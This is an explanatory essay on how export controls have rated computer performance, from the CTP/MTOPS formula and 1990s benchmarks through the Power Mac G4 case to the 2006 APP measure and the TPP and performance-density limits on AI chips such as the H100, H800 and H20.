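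D would be almost as good as C for a program whose processors did 10 million operations between messages, because the wait would take less than half a percent of the time. Programmers call such programs coarse-grained. In *Ultracomputers* (1992), Bell argued that computers with thousands of linked processors, then priced at $50 million to $300 million, were specialized because only highly parallel, coarse-grained programs could exploit them.

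Military programs differed in the same respect. Goodman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the research and development programs they examined could run adequately on clusters or networks of computers that were too common to control. Others, such as advanced acoustic signal processing, still needed the most powerful machines available, mainly because parallel computers ran some of the necessary methods inefficiently. For these programs, a traditional supercomputer could be much more useful than a cluster with the same total speed, even though the two could be equally useful for the first group.

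### Measured speeds in the 1990s

The NAS Parallel Benchmarks test this on real machines. In EP, short for "embarrassingly parallel", processors gather statistics from random numbers and hardly need to communicate. SP imitates an airflow simulation program and moves much more data. The table compares a Cray C90 with 16 powerful processors and a Cray T3D with 256 smaller ones. The EP times come from Saini and Bailey, and the SP times from Dagum's *SP Benchmark*. The speeds are NASA's standard operation counts, 100.9 billion for EP and 447.1 billion for SP, divided by these times.

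| Test | C90, 16 processors | T3D, 256 processors |
|---|---|---|
| EP | 9.35 seconds (10.8 gigaflops) | 5.74 seconds (17.6 gigaflops) |
| SP | 80.4 seconds (5.6 gigaflops) | 124.2 seconds (3.6 gigaflops) |

The T3D was 63 percent faster on EP, and the C90 was 54 percent faster on SP. The SP results are about a year older than the EP results, and later software may have changed the gap, but on each test the two machines' results date from within a few months of each other. If the order really depended on the program, no single number, including a benchmark score, could have ranked the two machines correctly for both programs.

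CTP's aggregation rule for shared memory counts 16 identical processors as at least 12.25 times one processor. The C90's measured speedups fell on either side of that figure. Its 16 processors were 15.7 times as fast as one on EP and 8.9 times as fast on SP.

The T3D had separate memories, so its coefficients fell as the machine grew. Going from 128 to 256 processors would raise its CTP by a factor of about 1.8 if each processor counted as one element, or 1.6 if each counted as two, assuming links fast enough to avoid a further discount. The measured gain was 2.0 on EP and 1.8 on SP. The discount was therefore about right, or somewhat too severe, for SP, the airflow test, and clearly too severe for EP, which needed little communication.

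Some machines fell far short of their peak. An Intel Paragon with 204 processors took 494.5 seconds on SP, a rate of 0.9 gigaflops. Its processors had a combined peak of 15.3 gigaflops, or about 75 megaflops each, so it ran at roughly 6 percent of peak. The C90 finished the same work six times as fast.

*Benchmarks of Vector and RISC/cache-based parallel supercomputers*, a page from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, describes a similar gap on a Cray T3E-900 with a peak of 900 gigaflops. The machine ran a fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies, at about 69 gigaflops, one-thirteenth of its peak. The laboratory attributed such results to the limited bandwidth between processors and memory in machines that relied on caches. The C90 largely avoided this bottleneck by spreading its data over many banks of very fast memory.

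Linpack, the test behind the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, gives much higher figures. It solves a large system of linear equations, and programmers can arrange most of the work as multiplications of small blocks of numbers, which reuse data from the cache. Even so, peak speed did not reliably predict which machine would be faster on Linpack. In a late-1990s list copied in Parallel.ru's *Top500*, an IBM SP at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had a peak of 504.5 gigaflops, and Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel had 281. On Linpack, the Japanese machine was slightly faster, at 229.7 gigaflops (82 percent of its peak) against the IBM's 226.9 (45 percent).

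### The gap in 2026

Current supercomputers show the same pattern, and for some programs the gap has become very large. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) gives the peak and Linpack speeds below, in petaflops (quadrillions of floating-point operations per second). The last two columns use results from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) solves equations in which each unknown depends on only a few others, so a processor does little arithmetic with each number it fetches. The same ten machines were still the fastest in November, according to TOP500 (2026).

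| Machine | Peak | Linpack | Share of peak | HPCG | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2,736 | 2,198 | 80% | 22.0 | 0.8% |
| El Capitan, US | 2,821 | 1,809 | 64% | 17.4 | 0.6% |
| Frontier, US | 2,056 | 1,353 | 66% | 14.1 | 0.7% |
| Aurora, US | 1,980 | 1,012 | 51% | 5.6 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER Booster, Germany | 1,226 | 1,000 | 82% | No result | |
| Fugaku, Japan | 537 | 442 | 82% | 16.0 | 3.0% |

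TOP500 calculates peak performance from advertised clock rates, which processors can sometimes exceed, so the percentages are approximate. El Capitan has the highest peak performance on the list, but LineShine's Linpack score is more than 20 percent higher than El Capitan's.

The differences are much larger on HPCG. El Capitan has more than five times Fugaku's peak but is only 9 percent faster. Aurora has 3.7 times Fugaku's peak but runs HPCG at about a third of Fugaku's speed. Ranking these machines by peak would seriously mislead a government worried about calculations of this kind. Using Linpack instead would hardly help, since Aurora also has more than twice Fugaku's Linpack speed.

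The length of the numbers also affects the ranking. On a third test, HPL-MxP, which allows a mix of shorter and longer numbers, LineShine came only fourth, at 7,920 petaflops. That was 3.6 times its speed on ordinary Linpack, a modest gain that TOP500 considers consistent with a design that has no graphics processors or other accelerators.

The speed of the C90, a 1990s machine, depended much less on the type of program. According to Saini and Bailey, one of its processors ran the seven floating-point NAS tests at between 447 and 711 Mflops, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. The slowest was a conjugate-gradient test related to HPCG, which LineShine runs at a hundredth of its Linpack speed. The tests differ and the C90 had unusually good memory, so this comparison does not measure a trend, but it helps explain why a peak-based rating seemed more reasonable when most supercomputers resembled the C90.

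### The case for a rough filter

Goodman and colleagues accepted that CTP might serve its purpose as well as any measure could. Officials needed a quick way to separate computers that deserved close scrutiny from those that companies could export with little paperwork, and CTP gave them a rough indicator of raw computing power. A 1993 revision had brought it closer to observed performance.

The researchers also pointed out that no single benchmark gave accurate results for even a fraction of existing computers across broad categories of applications. CoCom's members objected that every benchmark tests the compiler (the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions) and the operating system along with the machine, and they did not want hardware controls to depend on software.

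Results for the Intel Paragon support CoCom's objection. Dagum's *MG Benchmark* lists a Paragon with 256 processors that took 4.19 seconds with one operating system and 3.48 seconds with another, which made it 20 percent faster. A threshold between those two speeds would have required a licence for the faster version but not for the slower one. A customer could then have bought the slower version and changed the operating system after delivery.

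CTP also left out system software, which is hard to write well. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, a paper by American and Russian specialists, reported that Intel had spent hundreds of person-years learning how to manage its parallel computers efficiently. Without the resulting software, they wrote, the hardware was "all but useless". CTP therefore overstated what a buyer could do with bare hardware. But export officials had reason to assume that a determined government could eventually obtain or write the software, whereas software could not make up for a missing processor.

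CTP is easiest to defend when officials are comparing computers with similar designs. If every supplier provides roughly the same memory bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic speed, the machine with the higher peak speed will usually run real programs faster too. The researchers argued that this was ceasing to be true as computers and their uses became more diverse. They considered CTP an improvement on PDR and thought it had served rather well, but that its omissions might now be serious enough to justify re-examining it.

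### Standard benchmarks

In 1991 Bell advised the Commerce Department to use familiar test programs, and named Linpack, the Livermore Kernels and Specmarks. The Livermore Kernels were short loops typical of programs at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Specmarks were scores from a set of ordinary programs that workstation makers used for comparison. He also suggested that suppliers propose a threshold that would change over time, once the government had stated what it was trying to control.

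Several tests with separate limits could be more accurate than CTP. With one limit for EP and another for SP, officials could control both the T3D and the C90 for the work each did best. Bailey and colleagues had proposed four sets of tests for a similar reason. A single test would improve less on CTP. The top ten machines of 2026 reach between 51 and 82 percent of peak on Linpack, so rating them by Linpack instead of peak would change their relative scores by a factor of at most 1.6. The ratio of HPCG performance to peak differs by a factor of over ten between Aurora and Fugaku, but HPCG would be a poor test of a machine's ability to break codes.

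Benchmark results were incomplete because the tests took effort to run. Even in NASA's well-established programme, vendors had not supplied results for every problem size and number of processors. The November 2025 HPCG list (HPCG, 2025) still had scores for only 129 machines, just over a quarter of the TOP500. An export authority could require a test, but each larger configuration would then need another test or an estimate.

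A licence threshold would also reverse the manufacturer's incentive. A company that publishes a benchmark result to win customers wants a high score, and NASA guarded against exaggeration by reserving the right to run the vendor's program on an identical system. If NASA could not reproduce the result within 5 percent and the vendor did not resolve the discrepancy, it published its own figure. A company trying to avoid a licence wants a low score, and could submit a badly tuned program that would run just as slowly when an official repeated the test. To detect this, the government would need its own experts to find out how fast the machine could run.

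CTP was easier to check, because a manufacturer could not understate an adder's speed without contradicting its own manuals. Bell's proposal for a threshold that changed over time could have kept limits from going out of date, but it had a similar weakness, because suppliers had an obvious interest in proposing a rapid increase.

### A profile of several characteristics

Goodman and colleagues preferred to start from the applications. They proposed that the government list the military programs it most wanted to keep from other countries, then remove any that a country could run at comparable cost on computers too common to control. The cost would include the time and effort of adapting the program. They cite a 1994 paper in which Cray Research claimed that assembling and running a cluster of workstations would cost far more than buying a Cray with similar raw power. Cray had sales at stake,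 but the labour it described was real, and a comparison of hardware prices would have left it out.

For the programs that remained on the list, officials would look at a profile of the computer's characteristics rather than CTP alone. The researchers suggested at least these:

- raw performance, possibly still in MTOPS
- main memory
- interconnect bandwidth and latency
- speed of input and output
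- physical size, robustness and reliability
- ability to operate in real time

A weakness in one characteristic could offset a strength in another, so a very fast computer might be exportable if it had too little memory to run any program on the list.

Suppose a listed program needs 5,000 MTOPS, 1 gigabyte of memory and a latency below 20 microseconds. One computer rates 20,000 MTOPS but has a latency of 200 microseconds, and another rates 6,000 MTOPS with a latency of 10 microseconds. Both have enough memory. Under a limit of 7,000 MTOPS, only the first needs a licence, although only the second can run the program well. Under a profile, only the second would need one, unless the list also contained a program that the first could run.

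Buyers could evade some parts of a profile more easily than others. A buyer could order a computer with little memory, receive it without a licence and then install more, so officials would have to rate each machine at the largest memory it could hold. A buyer might also be able to speed up slow input and output by adding faster equipment. Latency and physical size are harder to change because they depend on the design of the whole machine.

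Getting the information for the profiles was a bigger obstacle. The government would have had to know each listed program's minimum memory, latency and other requirements, but Goodman and colleagues described hard data on how applications related to computer designs as inadequate and often nonexistent. Their interviews would have had to cover eight or more characteristics for a profile. Other governments would also have had to agree on all of these limits, or their companies could have sold computers that American companies could not.

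The government did not adopt the profile. In their 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer still looked for a range of performance levels in which to set a threshold. They concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before, because it was getting harder to find a program that was extremely important, within a potential adversary's abilities, and impossible to run well on computers that export controls could not effectively restrict.

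Benchmarks were considered again in 2004, when the Departments of Defense and Energy assessed the government's computing needs and benchmark tests as part of a review of the controls. In the resulting rule, published in the Federal Register in April 2006, the government acknowledged that CTP had significant shortcomings in ranking computers. CTP's replacement was also a measure of peak performance that exporters calculated from the hardware.

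## Why new processor designs broke the ranking

The specialists who met in December 1997 still considered MTOPS an effective way to rate a single computing element. By 2000, officials and manufacturers no longer trusted it even for that. One reason was that chip makers were adding a new kind of arithmetic unit to desktop processors to handle graphics and sound.

### Short-vector units

Graphics and sound programs repeat the same small calculation many times. To brighten a picture, for example, a program adds the same amount to every pixel, and a pixel's colour takes up far fewer than 64 bits. Chip makers therefore built short-vector units, which hold several short numbers in one wide register and operate on all of them with a single instruction. A 128-bit register can hold four 32-bit numbers.

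Vector supercomputers such as the Cray C90 work in a similar way, but on much longer rows of 64-bit numbers.

Suppose the 100 MHz processor from the earlier examples gains a unit that completes four 32-bit floating-point additions and four 32-bit multiplications in every cycle. The exporter divides the cycle time by four, so each kind of operation has an R of 400. The word-length adjustment at 32 bits is 2/3, which gives each a TP of 266.7. These are now the two fastest elements in the processor, so one of them counts in full and all the remaining elements count at 75 percent.

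| Element | TP | Added to CTP |
|---|---|---|
| Four 32-bit additions | 266.7 | 266.7 |
| Four 32-bit multiplications | 266.7 | 200 |
| 64-bit floating-point adder | 100 | 75 |
| 64-bit floating-point multiplier | 100 | 75 |
| Fixed-point adder | 33.3 | 25 |
| Whole processor | | 641.7 |

The rating rises from 200 to about 642 MTOPS if all the units can run together. The processor's 64-bit peak is still 200 Mflops, so a simulation that needs 64-bit arithmetic runs no faster. If the new unit cannot run alongside the 64-bit floating-point units, the exporter uses the combination with the highest CTP, which is the new unit and the fixed-point adder. The rating is then about 492 MTOPS, more than double the original.

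The extra speed is real, and some military work, such as processing radar images, can use 32-bit arithmetic. But officials make an error when they use the same number to compare this chip with a machine built for 64-bit simulation. A 100 MHz vector processor that does four 64-bit additions and four 64-bit multiplications per cycle, and has the same fixed-point adder, rates 725 MTOPS. Its rating is only 13 percent higher than the extended desktop chip's, although its 64-bit peak is four times as high.

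### The Power Mac G4

The best-known case is Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer released on 31 August 1999. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* gives the 450 MHz model's rating as 2,775 MTOPS. Five years earlier, any computer above 1,500 MTOPS had counted as a supercomputer.

The G4's processor had a short-vector unit that Apple called the Velocity Engine. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* quotes a speed of 0.8 to 3.2 gigaflops for the 400 MHz model, or two to eight operations per cycle. Those figures fit a chip that does one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication per cycle in its ordinary floating-point unit, and four of each at 32 bits in its vector unit. This is the extended processor above without its fixed-point adder. It rates 6.17 MTOPS per megahertz, or exactly 2,775 MTOPS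 at 450 MHz, so Apple probably calculated its rating this way. At the same clock speed, the 64-bit units alone would rate only 788 MTOPS.

Desktop computers other than the G4 were also affected. Dan Hoydysh of the computer maker Unisys testified for a coalition of manufacturers at a hearing on 28 October 1999, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000). He said that IBM had announced a line of Aptiva home computers rated above 2,000 MTOPS that week, and that Intel's newest chip rated about 1,700. A year earlier, comparable chips had rated about 500. At the long-run growth rate of 55 percent a year, that increase would have taken almost three years. Faster clocks alone are therefore unlikely to explain the increase, and Intel's Pentium III, introduced in 1999, had a vector unit for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

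The table shows the requirements for exporting these computers to Tier 3 countries such as China and Russia. None needed an individual licence for Tiers 1 and 2, and all needed one for Tier 4. The ratings for 2000 come from GAO and those for 2004 from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Computer | Rating in MTOPS | Civilian buyer in Tier 3 | Military buyer in Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Mac G4, 450 MHz, autumn 1999 | 2,775 | Ten days' notice | Licence |
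| IBM Aptiva, October 1999 | Over 2,000 | Ten days' notice | Licence |
| PC with Intel's newest chip, October 1999 | About 1,700 | Nothing | Nothing |
| PC with the fastest mass-market chip, August 2000 | 3,000 to 4,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Typical new desktop, 2004 | 6,000 to 12,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

The G4 was a dual-use product, and Apple could sell it to a civilian buyer in Tier 3 if it notified the Commerce Department and no agency objected within ten days. If an agency objected, Apple would have to apply for a licence. Apple's advertising was therefore inaccurate when it said that the US government had classified the G4 as a weapon, and so is the claim in many later accounts that the government banned its export to about 50 countries.

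The notice requirement still kept Apple out of those markets. An exporter had to name the final user, but Apple sold through distributors, who resold to other distributors. Hoydysh said the company was giving up sales of tens of thousands of computers in the last quarter of 1999. He had an interest in a high figure, but William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration, confirmed that one American company he did not name had decided not to market such machines in Tier 3. MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) quotes an Associated Press report that Apple could not market the G4 in more than 50 countries until January.

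The government had already decided to relax the controls before the G4 went on sale. In a briefing on 1 July 1999, published by the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), officials said it was not practical to control computers below 6,500 MTOPS. They planned to raise both the notice level and the military licence level to that figure. According to CCIA, a computer industry association, the higher limit for civilian buyers took effect at once, but the law required a six-month wait for the other two changes. Those two changes ended the restrictions on the G4 in Tier 3 in January 2000.

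Both the long wait and the formula contributed to the lost sales. With a rating of 788, the G4 would have been well below the old level of 2,000. Hoydysh said some companies had removed features from their products to stay below the threshold. Removing the G4's vector unit would have been enough, without slowing its 64-bit arithmetic.

High desktop ratings also took up officials' time. Reinsch reported more than 2,500 notices since February 1998, of which 205 drew an objection and nine ended in a denied licence. His department had to inspect every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery to Tier 3, even if the buyer was a bank that inspectors had already visited several times.

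Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, wanted to keep the lower level. He told the committee that the Energy Department had found that computers of about 4,000 MTOPS would directly help India, Pakistan and China design nuclear weapons. Reinsch argued that a few hundred MTOPS was enough to design modern weapons, and that software, experience and test data mattered more. The G4's rating was not far below 4,000, but if the weapon designers needed 64-bit arithmetic, the relevant part of its rating was 788, about a fifth of 4,000.

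### GAO's finding

In December 2000 GAO reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee that government computer experts and industry representatives agreed MTOPS was "outdated and invalid" for deciding which individual computers should need a licence. GAO had interviewed officials at the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and State, the Central Intelligence Agency and the three main weapons laboratories, and at Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Sun. Unlike the manufacturers, the laboratories did not stand to gain from lighter controls.

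GAO did not test any computers itself, and its only figure for the size of the error came from the December 1997 meeting. Specialists there found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by up to a factor of two. They warned that the gap might soon widen and recommended reassessing any control measure every two years. The Commerce Department's technical advisory committee, made up of industry and government specialists, added that the measure would cause export officials to treat computers of equal performance differently.

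GAO was wrong to describe MTOPS as heavily, if not exclusively, dependent on clock rate. The 100 MHz processor rates 200 MTOPS without its short-vector unit and 642 with it, at the same clock rate. GAO also wrote that MTOPS did not account for new processor designs, especially those that relied on moving data quickly inside the machine. This was true of memory and bus speeds, which the formula ignored, but the formula gave new arithmetic units too much credit for scientific work. Adding memory speed to the formula and removing short-word arithmetic from it would have addressed separate errors.

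Much of GAO's case concerned clusters, which the government could not control by rating individual computers more accurately. The report cites a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis that found clusters of ordinary parts performed up to a third as well as the best parallel computers with separate memories. Connecting the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Officials at Los Alamos cautioned that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Other specialists thought that some programs could not be adapted to clusters, so controls on individual machines might still work there.

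GAO also criticized the White House's justification for the new limit of 28,000 MTOPS. The law required the president to report on every potential military use of computers up to the new level. The 1998 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer had listed 172 such uses, but the president's report covered only 22. Forty-seven of the 172 were between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the change released from control.

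The government had set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because it expected computers with eight mass-market processors, rated at 26,000, to be widely available in early 2001. To the extent that short-vector units had raised those ratings, they also raised the limit for every other kind of machine. A 16-processor Cray C90, rated at 21,125 MTOPS, no longer needed an individual licence for a buyer in Tier 3.

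### Commerce's response and the alternatives

GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene a panel of experts to study how to fix the controls. It also recommended that the Defense Department determine what countermeasures the United States might need if other countries gained military advantages from licensed and unlicensed computers.

The Commerce Department generally accepted the findings about MTOPS and clusters but called a panel unnecessary and counterproductive, because government agencies were already reviewing the issue together. It said the best countermeasure was to maintain the US military's access to the latest computer technology. The Defense Department also objected to both recommendations. When GAO asked the two departments for evidence of their review, they provided none, so GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring both recommendations by law.

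GAO's report also describes 12 ideas for changing the controls, without judging whether they would work. The simplest was to count processors. Stephen Bryen, a former Defense Department official known for favouring strict controls, had told the House committee that exempting computers with fewer than eight processors would solve the desktop problem. Hoydysh, who had often opposed him, was receptive. Reinsch said the government had already built this idea into its limit of 12,300 MTOPS, which was eight times the rating of one Pentium III. He pointed out that eight of Intel's forthcoming Itanium processors would rate over 40,000, so a limit based on a fixed number of processors would rise automatically as chips improved.

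Members of the advisory committee thought counting processors was no more accurate than MTOPS. Experts disagreed on what counted as a processor, and a few powerful vector processors could do more scientific work than eight ordinary ones, so the rule would have needed exceptions.

The committee also studied watts per MTOPS, a measure used in Japan to assess the environmental effects of computers. It rejected the measure because two equally fast machines could score differently if they had different cases, power supplies or disk drives. Other experts suggested requiring a licence for any computer fast enough to join the TOP500 list, which would have made the threshold rise with the market.

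In the proposal most relevant to the ranking problem, Defense Department officials were considering a control based on the bandwidth between processors and main memory, possibly combined with the number of processors. It would have singled out the vector supercomputers made by Cray, NEC and Fujitsu. Industry experts put that market at about 300 machines a year. Bryen had also asked for a measure of how closely a machine's processors and memory were linked.

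The government rejected both approaches when it replaced CTP. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), all the alternatives suggested since 1999, from counting processors to including memory or interconnect bandwidth, were hard to define or required more confidential information from manufacturers than CTP did.

### What officials changed in 2006

The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), shows which of CTP's faults officials most wanted to correct. The United States and Japan proposed it in 2005, and the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted it that December. The formula is:

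APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + … + Wn × Rn

R is each processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, measured in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and computers rated above 0.75 WT began to need a licence for export to Tier 3 countries.

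The extended processor completes two 64-bit operations per cycle at 100 MHz, so its R is 0.0002 teraflops. Multiplied by 0.3, this gives 0.00006 WT. The short-vector unit adds nothing to R because it works only on 32-bit numbers. It also doesn't qualify the processor for the higher weight given to vector processors. A vector processor must have at least eight registers that each hold at least 64 numbers of 64 bits, and the U.S. Department of Commerce says in its guide to the new measure that the multimedia units in common microprocessors fall short.

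The table compares the original and extended processors with the vector processor described earlier. The last two columns show how many processors sharing a memory would take a machine past the last Tier 3 limit under CTP and the first under APP.

| 100 MHz processor | 64-bit peak in Mflops | CTP in MTOPS | APP in WT | Processors to exceed 190,000 MTOPS | Processors to exceed 0.75 WT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
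| Original | 200 | 200 | 0.00006 | 1,086 | 12,501 |
| With short-vector unit | 200 | 642 | 0.00006 | 331 | 12,501 |
| Vector supercomputer | 800 | 725 | 0.00072 | 304 | 1,042 |

Under CTP, a buyer could have about three times as many original processors as extended ones, although both kinds did 64-bit arithmetic at the same speed. APP rates the two equally. It rates the vector processor 12 times as high as either, because its peak is four times as high and the weight APP gives it is three times as large.

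Officials added the weights because they thought CTP underrated vector supercomputers, which usually ran real programs closer to their peak speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the 0.3 weight for non-vector machines a rough approximation, based on how the two kinds of machine compared in performance across a range of applications. The weight therefore allows indirectly for slow memory, but by the same amount for every non-vector machine. The cutoff is also sharp, since a processor whose registers hold 63 numbers gets a third of the weight of one whose registers hold 64.

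APP is still a theoretical peak with no term for memory. The earlier computers A and B, whose memory speeds differ by a factor of 16, both rate 0.00006 WT. But APP is much easier to calculate than CTP because an exporter can usually find the clock rate and the number of 64-bit operations per cycle in published literature.

Officials left CTP's graded discount for the interconnect out of APP. The machine with 1,024 processors and separate memories rated 36,025 MTOPS with links of 20 Mbyte/s and 9,700 with links of 5 Mbyte/s. If each processor does 100 million 64-bit operations a second, its APP is about 0.031 WT at either link speed. APP also isn't reduced for large numbers of processors, so a Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors rates exactly four times as high as one with 1,024.

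The distinction between proprietary and commercial networks remained. The U.S. Department of Commerce gives the example of the SGI Altix 4700, in which a proprietary network connects up to 512 processors in a group and ordinary commercial links connect the groups. A machine with 20 groups, totaling 10,240 processors, has the same 0.98 WT rating as a single group.

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which replaced CTP, counts only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and drops CTP's credit for logical and whole-number operations. A computer that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an APP of zero, even if it can test billions of keys a second to break codes.

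## Peak-rate limits on AI chips and clusters

Since officials adopted APP in 2006, AI developers have moved most of their arithmetic to 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, which APP does not count. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore needed another measure in October 2022, when the United States set out to keep the most powerful AI chips from China. Like CTP, the measure it chose was a theoretical rate adjusted for word length.

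### Total processing performance

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the word length in bits. The speed is based on multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a third, and counts as two operations. AI programs consist largely of matrix multiplications, which perform billions of multiply-accumulates.

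If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. If it supports several word lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest result, as under CTP. Some chips can double their speed by skipping zeros, but that extra speed doesn't count. Under CTP, exporters similarly disregarded multiplications that finished early because one of the numbers was 0 or 1.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It does 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same TPP. The H20, a slower version that Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a TPP of 2,368.

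The table compares the credit that one operation receives under CTP and TPP, relative to a 64-bit operation.

| Word length in bits | CTP | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 16 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 5/12 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 3/8 | 1/16 |

When a unit does four 16-bit operations in place of one 64-bit operation, its rating doubles under CTP but stays the same under TPP. TPP therefore seems to avoid the fault that inflated the Power Mac G4's rating.

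It does so only if halving the word length no more than doubles the speed. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Nvidia's B300 runs three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its TPP is 50 percent higher at 4 bits. In December 2025, IFP knew of no leading company that used the 4-bit speed to train large models. The higher figure therefore overstated the chip's advantage for training, as the G4's rating had for scientific work.

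### Speed paired with link bandwidth

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if its speed multiplied by its word length was at least 4,800 and its connections to chips other than memory could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (Gbyte/s) in total. Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the A100, narrowly met both limits, scoring 4,992 on the first and exactly 600 on the second.

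Nvidia responded by slowing the links. The A800 was an A100 with links slowed to 400 Gbyte/s, and the H800 was a version of the H100 with links slowed to the same speed. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds. Performance density, in the fourth column, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

| Chip | 16-bit speed in teraflops | TPP | Performance density | Links in Gbyte/s | Memory bandwidth in Gbyte/s |
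|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H800 was more than three times as fast as the rule's speed limit, yet it needed no licence because its links to other chips were too slow to meet the second test. Officials had reason to consider link speed, because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. But slower links delay only the exchange. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 10 milliseconds of communication on H100s. On H800s, the communication takes 22.5 milliseconds, so the step takes 122.5 milliseconds instead of 110, or 11 percent longer. A program that communicated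 more would slow down more, but programmers can often reduce the delay by having chips calculate while they exchange data.

Chinese companies could buy the H800 for nearly seven months before the United States blocked its sale, according to a 2025 IFP report on the H20. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 and V3 models largely on Nvidia chips, most of them H800s and H20s.

CTP's designers had guarded against this kind of redesign by exempting the first twelve fast elements from the discount for slow links. The 2022 rule had no such exception. This comparison is an inference from the two rules, but it points to a weakness in requiring both conditions, because a designer could avoid the rule by failing whichever one was easier to fail.

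### Performance density

A year later the government removed the link condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, kept 4,800 as the main limit. It replaced the old calculation with TPP because companies had complained that there were several ways to calculate a chip's TOPS. It also introduced performance density.

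A limit on speed alone was weak because a buyer could combine several smaller chips. Suppose a manufacturer divided an H100, which has an area of 814 square millimetres, into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800, but together they would do as much arithmetic as the original. Each would still have the H100's performance density of 19.4, because its speed and area would both be a quarter of the original's. A limit on density therefore covers small chips that use advanced technology.

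The 2023 rule combined the two measures as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for a data-centre chip going to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice |

For chips in the last two rows, the exporter notified the government and waited up to 25 days for its decision. This worked much like the ten-day notice for the G4.

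The limits left a small gap for chips with a low TPP. If the manufacturer divided the H100 into ten chips instead of four, each would have a TPP of 1,583, just too low for the density test to apply. The gap was less useful than it looks because connecting so many chips would add to the cost and slow down communication.

A designer could also lower the density by doing less arithmetic on the same area. The H20 uses the H100's silicon die design with many of the computing cores switched off. Its TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400 and its density is 9 percent below 3.2, so it escaped even the notice requirement. But Nvidia had to use a full-sized die to deliver 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic.

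The area used to calculate performance density includes only dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in advanced chips, so a manufacturer could not lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older technology.

### The H20's memory

The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had faster memory than the H100, which made it well suited to inference (running a trained model). According to IFP, it was 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, although the H100 had nearly seven times its TPP.

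A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a language model has 70 billion weights (the numbers it learned in training), each of which takes up one byte. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip must read all 70 gigabytes from memory. The H20 can do this 57 times a second and the H100 48 times, so the H20 produces 19 percent more tokens per second. The chip does only one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the arithmetic units in both chips are idle most of the time.

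The H20's advantage over the H100 depends on how many users the chip serves together. A chip can read the weights once and produce a token for each of several users. Above about 37 users, the H20 is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. At about 44 users the two chips are equally fast, and with several hundred the H100 can be more than six times as fast. Training also requires a lot of arithmetic for each number read, so the H20's low TPP limited it much more as a training chip.

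Which chip was faster therefore depended on the program, as with the Cray C90 and T3D. The H20's advantage had become more important because developers were using inference to improve their models. IFP mentions that they used inference to generate training data and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

In December 2024 the government began controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that AI processors use. The limit was another density, 2 Gbyte/s per square millimetre of the memory package. It did not apply to HBM in the same package as a processor, so a Chinese company needed a licence to buy the memory stacks alone but could still buy an H20 that contained them. News of the plan had leaked almost six months earlier, and IFP says Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

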